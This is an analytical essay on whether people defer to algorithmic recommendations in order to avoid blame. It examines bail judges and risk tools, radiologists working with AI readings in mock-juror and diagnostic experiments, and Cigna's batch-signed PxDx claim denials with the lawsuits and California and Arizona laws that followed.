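An election changes how closely the public watches bail judges, whereas Kentucky's reform changed the recommendation. Elections are therefore the closest these courts come to a test of stronger accountability. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges before and after competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct changed little, and the paper concludes that this sort of scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

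The study covers 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases. According to the appendix by Angelova and colleagues, over the whole period judges released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. They could therefore have deferred to it much more often when an election approached.

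The timing is good evidence that judges respond to outside pressure. Neither tiredness nor a sudden, temporary belief that the algorithm had become more accurate is a likely explanation. But detaining a high-risk defendant both follows the recommendation and makes a judge look tough on crime, so a judge who simply became stricter before an election would appear to be deferring more. Overriding a recommendation to detain may also be especially politically risky when a rival is campaigning against the judge.

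The invented Kentucky example shows why the direction of a recommendation matters. With 100 units of blame at stake, a recommendation that removed a fifth of them was enough to persuade the judge to release a defendant with a 6% risk. If an election doubles the blame, the expected blame for release rises to 9.6 units even with the recommendation, while the drawback of money bail stays at 5, so the judge overrides the recommendation to release. More accountability makes this judge less likely to follow a recommendation to release, and would make the same judge more likely to follow one to detain, because it favours the decision that nobody can prove wrong.

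The finding about misconduct is weaker evidence. Suppose judges detained another 10 of every 100 high-risk defendants before an election. Only a fifth of all defendants were high risk, so this would mean detaining two more of every 100 defendants overall. Even if half of them would have committed misconduct, the overall rate would fall by one percentage point, which would be hard to detect with 17 judges. The extra detention may therefore have prevented some misconduct that doesn't show clearly in the data. Still, the study shows no sign of the large improvement that supporters of stronger accountability might hope for.

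Elections are also a crude form of outcome accountability, because voters rarely hear about the people a judge jailed needlessly. A review board that examined a sample of both releases and detentions, and asked judges how they made each decision, might have a different effect.

### When overriding makes the decision worse

Whether deference is a failure of oversight depends on how good the overrides are. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured the quality of judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool.

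The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, they compared the misconduct that followed with the misconduct that would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores.

Some of those 80 would be people the judge had detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release many of the people that strict ones detain. The researchers used the change in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given score went free. The estimate depends on extending that pattern beyond the data, though several other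 ways of extending it gave similar results.

About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

For most of these judges, deferring more often would have reduced misconduct without jailing more people. Their review raised the error rate. A judge who trusts the algorithm over their own opinion would usually be right to do so, and one who follows it only to avoid blame would still often make a better decision. But a rule against overrides would also prevent the good ones. Judges can't easily find out whether their own overrides help, because a defendant detained by mistake never gets the chance to show that release would have been safe.

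The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details such as an address in another state, and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

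After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, without noticeably improving their results. Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that it could also reflect a fear of public scrutiny. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Training might help a judge who misjudges the risk, but it would do little for one who judges it correctly and is worried about press coverage.

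### Judges who ignored the recommendations

Judges often override algorithmic recommendations, so the cover these offer cannot be irresistible. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied the same Kentucky reform and found that it did much less than the legislature had intended. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Individual judges ranged from almost never granting it to granting it to more than 70% of these defendants.

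These results are compatible with Albright's because Albright counted how often judges demanded money, while Stevenson and Doleac counted how often defendants left jail. Many defendants had been paying their bail and going home before the reform, so lenient bail saved them money without changing whether they were released. This could explain why lenient bail rose by 15 points and releases by only four. Lenient bail also started from a low rate, and judges still demanded money from roughly half of the defendants who were supposed to be released without it.

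The reversal fits less well with the theory that the law gave judges cover. If the law had permanently moved some of the blame to the legislature, the effect would probably have lasted. Perhaps judges found that voters did not accept the excuse, or perhaps part of the early rise came from the attention that any new reform gets.

Virginia's results were even less encouraging. In 2002, it adopted a tool to identify nonviolent offenders who could safely receive a lighter punishment than prison or jail. The share who received one fell from 34% to 33%. Stevenson and Doleac think a risk score could in theory give "political cover" to a judge who wants to be lenient, but that judges who depend on voters or a legislature to keep their jobs still have strong reasons to look tough. They contrast both states with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors supported bail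 reform. Jail populations there fell sharply, though the state had made many changes besides its risk tool.

Many Pennsylvania judges barely knew about the sentencing algorithm that the state introduced in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges, along with probation officers and sentencing commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the algorithm's output, and neither could remember it ever making a difference. One judge did not believe the tool was in use in their county and phoned a supervisor during the interview to check. The commission's own data also showed no effect.

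Judges ignored the tool partly out of distrust, and about half worried that a formula would overlook the defendant's humanity. But Pruss argues that algorithm aversion in the usual sense does not explain why even enthusiasts for risk assessment ignored it. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the risk score from what judges saw, leaving only a small box on a form. For low- and high-risk defendants, the box showed the words "Additional Information" and a suggestion that the judge order a background report. Most judges had settled habits about when to order one, many found the reports unhelpful, and a report could take 60 days or more.

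That note did not recommend a sentence, so a judge could hardly cite it to defend one. Kentucky's judges could cite a specific recommendation from the legislature when criticized. The difference fits Albright's view that recommendations matter separately from predictions, although the two states also differed in the kind of decision, the training and the paperwork.

None of these judges could delegate their decisions, so the studies cannot show how many would have liked to. Most of the Pennsylvania judges sounded as though they would refuse. One said in the first ten seconds of the interview that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said unprompted that judges don't like being told what to do, though none thought this applied to them.

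## Radiologists, AI readings and jurors

A radiologist examines scans and signs a report that other doctors act on. If the report misses a tumour, the patient may find out later and sue. An unnecessary follow-up test rarely leads to a lawsuit, just as a bail judge rarely has to answer for a needless detention. Many radiologists now work with AI systems that mark scans as normal or abnormal. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings on the images permanently, so a patient's lawyer could learn that the radiologist had overridden a warning.

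### A missed abnormality in front of a jury

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* on how jurors might judge such an override. They gave 1,334 American adults the story of a lawsuit against a radiologist. In the version given to 652 of them, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the version given to the other 682, the radiologist had missed a cancer in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

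Participants answered a single question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, according to Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. The stories differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether it had caught the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* lists the share who sided with the plaintiff:

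| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overriding a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist's defense. The share of jurors siding with the plaintiff was 16.6 percentage points higher than without AI in the bleed case and 13.5 points higher in the cancer case. When the radiologist agreed with a wrong AI, that share was only 6.3 and 1.7 points lower than without AI, and neither reduction was statistically significant. But each group had only about 130 people, so the bleed result is compatible with anything from an 18-point reduction to a small increase.

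Agreeing with the AI protected radiologists more when participants knew that its all-clears were almost always right. In the bleed case, the share siding with the plaintiff was then 22 percentage points lower than with no AI, or about 60% of the no-AI level. In the cancer case it was 9 points lower, which could be chance. Learning that half of the AI's flags were false alarms removed the whole penalty for overriding it in the bleed case, but less than half in the cancer case.

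Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think of AI as magic, and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the false alarms better than the effect of the 1% figure, which makes the AI look nearly perfect. Participants given the 1% figure may have thought that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, a competent radiologist could miss it too. If so, people would blame radiologists less for sharing a more accurate AI's mistakes, and more for making mistakes by contradicting it.

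### The same dose, with and without the AI's support

Experiments on cancer treatment also suggest that people judge a doctor by whether the AI agreed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a doctor who had harmed a patient with either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. American adults rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

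Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new groups, including 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so the opinions of doctors matter more there than those of the public. Arranging the averages by the dose the patient received shows what the AI's support was worth:

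| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' averages, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

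The dose and the harm are the same within each pair of rows, and every group gave a higher rating when the AI had backed the doctor, although some differences are small enough to be due to chance. Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, but by only 0.42 points in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues treat their result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the effect is about two-thirds smaller. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed.

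There was no version without AI, so these ratings cannot separate a reward for agreeing with the AI from a penalty for disagreeing. The lawsuits over missed scans suggest that it is mostly a penalty. In both sets of experiments, every doctor had also harmed a patient, and none had followed a false alarm that led only to an unnecessary test.

### What to do with a doubtful flag

Lawsuits over false alarms seem uncommon. In the American claims data described in *Malpractice in Radiology*, radiologists were sued most often for diagnostic errors, mainly failures to make a diagnosis. This affects how a radiologist who cares only about liability would respond to an AI flag on a scan that looks normal to them.

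In this invented example, losing a lawsuit over a missed abnormality costs the radiologist 1,000 units, and an unnecessary follow-up test brings 5 units of legal risk. Every miss goes to a jury, which sides with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time, as participants did in the bleed case. (Few misses reach a jury in practice, but the ratio between the two risks is what matters here.) If the chance of an abnormality is *p*, dismissing the flag has an expected cost of 729*p*, and ordering a test has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). The radiologist will order the test whenever *p* is above about 0.7%.

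That threshold would be 0.9% at the rate for cases without AI, and 1.0% if jurors knew that half of the AI's flags were wrong. The penalty for overriding the AI therefore makes only a modest difference. Most of the pressure comes from the imbalance between misses and false alarms, which existed before AI. The AI adds pressure mainly by flagging scans the radiologist would otherwise have passed as normal.

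The harm to patients depends on how many of those flags are false. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites typical figures for AI that reads chest X-rays, which flags 87% of abnormal images and clears 89% of normal ones. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have an abnormality, such a system flags about 17 of them and 108 of the other 980. Suppose the radiologist's own judgement would correctly dismiss 97 of the 108 false flags but also 2 of the 17 real ones. About 2% of the dismissed flags would then be real, which is above the threshold, so a radiologist who cares only about liability orders a test for all 125 flagged patients. Compared with relying on the radiologist's own judgement, this catches two more abnormalities and sends 97 more people for tests they don't need.

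Patients gain from this only if one miss harms them more than about 49 false alarms do. A missed brain bleed might well be that harmful. But a false alarm can also be dangerous in the stroke case, because the doctor was waiting to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding. A patient whose stroke came from a clot could lose the drug's benefit while doctors investigated a bleed that wasn't there.

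False alarms are already common in breast cancer screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that nearly half of women screened over ten years in the United States have at least one. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European screening recommendations, lists medical costs and discomfort among the harms, and says women may be less likely to attend later screenings. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". When they agree with a false alarm, the patient goes through anxiety and extra tests, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

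### Whether radiologists follow that incentive

A small 2023 pilot study by Bernstein and colleagues tested whether radiologists defer more when the AI's result stays on record. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided who needed a follow-up scan. The first session had no AI. In the others, the researchers supplied fake AI results, which were deliberately wrong for 12 X-rays. They told the radiologists in one session that nobody would save the AI's results, and in another that the results would stay in the patient's file. They left out one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story.

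| Error by the radiologist | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded follow-up, after a false flag | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer, after a false all-clear | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the AI's result on record raised the rate of unneeded follow-ups by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI then seems legally safer. But with only eight false flags and five radiologists, the difference is about two readings out of 40. The increase in missed cancers could be due to chance.

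The AI had a much larger effect, even when the radiologists believed that its results would disappear. False flags then raised unneeded follow-ups by 29 points, and false all-clears made missed cancers about ten times as common. Fear of a lawsuit doesn't explain well why radiologists followed false all-clears, because agreeing with the AI gives them so little protection. They probably believed the AI, or searched less carefully once it had given an answer. A box around the suspicious area reduced missed cancers to 20.7%, perhaps because it saved effort that the radiologists could put into the other images.

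The radiologists knew that no patient could sue them over the experiment, so a real record might affect them more. Fear of lawsuits is common. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named it as a source of stress. The paper also discusses full delegation, in which AI would read some scans alone, but predicts that this would add to radiologists' liability risk if the AI missed something. In a European survey it cites, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm caused by an AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Radiologists who expect to remain responsible have little reason to see delegation as a way to avoid liability.

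### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

A possible safeguard is for radiologists to form an opinion before they see the AI's result. Bernstein, Baird and others tested how jurors would view this in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, later published in *Nature Health* (2026). They gave 282 people the case of the brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

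About 75% of jurors (106 of 142) sided with the plaintiff after the single reading, compared with 53% (74 of 140) after the double reading. Carey points out in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the lower figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist who had no AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the scan independently first seems to have removed the penalty for overriding a correct AI.

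Participants may have seen two readings as a sign of care, and so judged the process as well as the outcome. This seems more likely than Carey's suggestion that the single reading may have looked like passive deference to the AI, because the radiologist rejected the AI's warning in both versions of the story. But the experiment changed both the number of readings and their order. A radiologist who saw the AI's result first and then checked the scan twice might have received the same credit. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

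For the patient in the story, the second reading made no difference. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied how an independent first reading affects diagnosis by observing 19 veterinary radiologists as they looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

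The AI was more accurate than these radiologists, so ignoring it led to more errors. Those who saw its result from the start did slightly better overall, although they also accepted more of its mistakes. Making their own reading first kept the others more independent of the AI but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

### Doctors who gave up the right answer

An independent first opinion should help most when an AI has stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made its advice steadily worse. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings,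 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected those who answered first to cope better as the AI failed, but the groups did not differ in overall accuracy. On the last ten recordings, those who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's advice first.

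That last difference, taken alone, has a p-value of about 0.09 based on the published averages and spreads, so it could be chance, and we can't conclude that answering first did harm. But a large benefit looks unlikely, because by the same calculation any advantage from answering first would be about two points at most.

The safeguard failed because people in the group that answered first often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their final answers became less accurate than their initial ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had read that it was 96% accurate. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

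Nobody in this experiment faced a lawsuit, so the participants were not following the AI for legal protection. They were also classifying short recordings with no patient present, so the results may not carry over to scans. A review of AI for lung nodules, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, is more encouraging. In the two studies that compared when radiologists consulted the AI, they found about two percentage points more of the nodules if they did so after their own reading instead of during it. Consulting the AI afterwards took longer, although Fogliato and colleagues found no such delay.

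### Protecting the signer and protecting the patient

An independent first reading therefore has a large effect on how jurors see the radiologist and a small or uncertain effect on the diagnosis. The jurors judged only a radiologist who kept the original opinion, whereas the participants in the heart-sound experiment went wrong by abandoning theirs.

Suppose a radiologist first records a bleed, then sees the AI's all-clear and signs a report that there is none. If the first opinion was right, the file contains proof that the radiologist saw the bleed and dropped the finding after seeing the AI's result. Jurors might be harsher on this radiologist than on one who read the scan only once. A radiologist who feared that would have a reason never to change a first opinion, which would protect patients from the AI's errors but also prevent the AI from helping to correct the radiologist's mistakes.

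The double reading does little about false alarms either. In the earlier example, replacing the single-reading verdict rate of 75% with the double-reading rate of 53% raises the threshold for dismissing a flag from about 0.7% to 0.9%. A radiologist who cares only about liability would still order a test for almost every flag.

Patients may benefit more from a rule for settling disagreements between two readings. European guidelines for breast screening recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently and settle disagreements by consensus or with a third reader. According to *ESR Essentials*, this reduces the number of women called back for more tests without reducing the number of cancers found. Someone has to examine each disagreement, and the first reader does not have to decide alone whether to change their reading.

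Similarly, Virtual Radiologic, an American company whose chief medical officer Carey interviewed, runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report, so that the result cannot influence the first reading. If the AI's result differs from the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to amend the report. Only these cases take extra time, which would ease the trade-off between reading time and liability that Bernstein describes in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). Carey gives no figures on whether this has prevented errors or lawsuits.

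Even a careful second reader sees one patient at a time, so a gradual decline in the AI's performance is hard to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share accountability because they can monitor results across many patients. A hospital that compared the AI's flags with later diagnoses could discover that the system was failing and switch it off before more doctors had to decide whether to trust it.

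## Doctors who sign an insurer's automated denials

Doctors who sign denials for health insurers seldom have to explain their decisions, whereas radiologists know that a patient may one day question a report they sign. Denials at the insurer Cigna are unusually well documented because reporters obtained records of how many its doctors signed and how quickly.

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor an insurer employs to rule on claims. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

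### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") lists the diagnoses that justify each of about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna automatically pays claims whose codes match the list. It sends the others to a medical director, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. The doctor signs off on these escalated decisions with an electronic signature.

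Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patient files. "We literally click and submit," said one, who said 50 claims took ten seconds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors signed at least 264,000 of these denials. The busiest signed 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

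The totals come from an internal spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx". Former doctors said that the column counted denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about it. Some claims may have taken longer than the 1.2-second average, and the former doctor's estimate implies 0.2 seconds per claim, but nobody can read a patient's file in either time.

In its published reply, Cigna said that PxDx pays 94% of the claims it handles automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. Patients have already had their treatment, and their doctors can resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna's figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims PxDx handled, it handled about five million in two months.

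The main dispute is over what the doctors did with the mismatches. Cigna says a physician reviews each one individually and is sent no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Cigna also told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

PxDx matches codes by fixed rules and does not learn or make predictions, so it is not AI in the usual sense. Cigna (2025) even denied in court that it is an "algorithm", although comparing codes with a list is one by any ordinary definition. The case is still relevant to AI because the weak point is the doctor's signature, which comes after the software has produced its answer. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once would be no better at checking a language model's output, and probably worse, because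 a model's mistakes are harder to anticipate than a gap in a list. Insurers already use AI to process claims. The insurance broker NFP cites a US Senate committee report that linked such software to a surge in denials of post-acute care, which patients need after a hospital stay.

### Why a name on the letter changed so little

There were too many claims for the doctors to review each one properly. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, found that Cigna's internal dashboards allotted four minutes to a prior authorization, a request to approve treatment in advance. At that pace, 300,000 claims would have kept about 60 doctors busy full-time for two months. The dashboard went to just over 70 doctors, who had other cases to decide. PxDx claims are simpler than prior authorizations, but even at one minute each, they would have required about 15 doctors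 working full-time over the same period.

The system also saved money only because nobody did that work. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built it, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, probably less than it would cost to have a nurse and a doctor look at each claim.

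Cigna says the savings go to employers and other clients, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. But Muney was certain that PxDx had improved the company's profits.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. The trade publication HealthLeaders cites a study of Affordable Care Act health plans in which fewer than 1% of people tried to overturn a denial. Van Terheyden did appeal. A different Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Neither appeal went back to the doctor who had signed the first letter.

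The earlier model, whose figures are invented, assumed that every error brought blame. On that assumption, a reviewer who minded only effort and blame would check a case if an error would bring more than 500 units of blame. If people question only 5% of wrong denials, that threshold rises to 10,000. With 1,000 units of blame at stake, effort and expected blame then total 11 units for a proper review and 2 for an unread signature. Wrong denials may attract more appeals than correct ones, but at this level of blame the reviewer would find checking worthwhile only if people questioned more than half of the wrong denials.

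In that example, a doctor who was questioned would take all the blame despite having used the software, but the chance of being questioned is too small to affect the decision. The Cigna case is therefore weak evidence that people defer to machines to escape blame, because signing seems to have carried so little risk of blame. Patients could learn from the signature whom to ask, but it did not give them an easy way to ask or make the doctor likely to hear from them. Approval fatigue can't be the main explanation either, since even a rested doctor could not have reviewed 60,000 claims in a month.

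Managers questioned doctors about their speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Debby Day, a former medical director who handled more complex requests, told Rucker and Armstrong that her bosses discussed how long she took but never whether she was right. In 2020, they put her on a plan that required a productivity score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. She said she asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her.

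Day mostly reviewed recommendations from nurses, not software. She said some colleagues pasted in the nurse's wording for a denial and moved on, which insiders called "click and close". If so, doctors can defer in this way to people as well as to software. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp recommendations. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because denials take longer. Another former medical director said the opposite, because the nurses had already written the justification for denying. Cigna denies that it ties doctors' pay to their denials or their speed, but in a 2019 email Day's boss listed case volume as a factor in raises and bonuses.

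When a denial does end in court, the insurer is usually the defendant. In a separate investigation, ProPublica described a woman with a rare cancer whose insurer, Aetna, refused to pay for proton beam therapy. Three Aetna doctors reviewed the case, none of them a radiation oncologist. In 2018, a jury awarded her family $25.6 million from the company. Her oncologist testified that one of the doctors had conceded on the phone that the treatment might be right, but said he "can't do anything about it" because it did not meet company policy. The Aetna doctor denied he would ever say this. If the oncologist remembered correctly, the reviewer was accountable for a decision he did not feel free to change.

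Reviewers can keep working after criticism from a court. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers Continue to Rely on Doctors Whose Judgments Have Been Criticized*, one psychiatrist's recommendations came up in at least 12 lawsuits over 15 years. The insurers won four of those cases, so the number of lawsuits alone does not show that her judgement was poor.

### A doctor who "pushes the button"

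Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their complaint, as quoted by News 12, alleged that the company used PxDx because "it knows it will not be held accountable for wrongful denials". The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, because they were the ones using the system.

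*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected this argument. The judge found that plans with this promise plainly do not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

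The judge was ruling only on whether the case could proceed, so he took most of the patients' allegations as true and did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law. He dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six also could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their claims. The other three could argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law.

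The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027 when the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August. They proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask for permission to represent a wider class. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August, and lawyers had begun to question its witnesses under oath. The lawyers are sharing that testimony with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The California defendants are Cigna companies, so a victory for the patients would not make any of the doctors liable.

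### What California and Arizona require

Before California legislated on AI, its law already reserved decisions on medical necessity for licensed physicians and other competent clinicians, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state's AI law, SB 1120, which the law firm Proskauer says took effect on 1 January 2025, also specifies what the clinician has to consider. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect on 1 July 2026.

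| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's task | Consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances | Review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation |
| Software | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | The law does not mention it |
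| Penalties | Fall on the insurer | The law adds none |

*California SB 1120* (AGORA, 2024) covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. The law also covers reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx operates. The state regulator can fine a health plan for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation by a plan is a crime (California Legislature, 2025), but the law sets no penalty for a doctor who signs a denial without reviewing it.

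Arizona came close to setting one. An early version of the bill would have made it "unprofessional conduct" for a clinician to deny a claim without individual review, which could have put the doctor's licence at risk. It would also have banned the use of AI to deny claims. Legislators removed both provisions, and the enacted *House Bill 2175* (Arizona Legislature, 2025) contains little more than the duties in the table. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) still describes the law as banning AI from being the final decision-maker. That is a fair description of its effect on denials if doctors do the review the law requires.

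Arizona law already required a medical director to sign every direct denial of prior authorization on medical grounds, and made that director responsible for it, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175*. In September 2025, another law abolished the signature requirement. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that insurers must still keep an internal record of the doctor responsible. Arizona now requires more judgement from the doctor, but the people affected by a denial may find it harder to learn which doctor was responsible.

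In California, a denial letter to a treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This could make questions more likely than a signature alone would. If one in every 100 of the 121,000 denials that Cigna's busiest signer handled had led to a five-minute call from the treating doctor, the signer would have spent about 100 hours on the phone, in addition to the 40 hours spent signing.

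Neither law sets a minimum time for a review. California sets maximum times, generally five business days for a request made before or during treatment and 72 hours for an urgent one. A regulator can therefore spot a late decision from its date, but needs other evidence to prove that a doctor signed without reading.

It is unclear whether either law has changed how long doctors spend on claims or how many they deny. Arizona's took effect only five months ago, and the legislature's budget staff said beforehand that they could not estimate its impact. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1628* describes a further proposal to make health plans report denial data annually from July 2027. Denial rates alone would not show whether doctors had started reading files, because rates could also fall if insurers stopped checking cheap claims.

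### Fast approvals and individual denials

Insurers defend automation mainly as faster and cheaper. Cigna says that PxDx gets doctors paid faster for common procedures. Muney argued that reviewing every rejection by hand would require many more medical directors, which would raise the cost of medicine. He also argued that everyone gains when insurers refuse to pay for unneeded care. Cigna gives the example of vitamin D testing, for which it accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes. It says that for patients with none of those diagnoses, the test result does not improve treatment.

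Doctors who want individual review reply that a code leaves out too much. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims PxDx sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. In the Arizona Medical Association's article, a doctor in private practice says that automated denials are often easy to recognise because they don't follow clinical logic.

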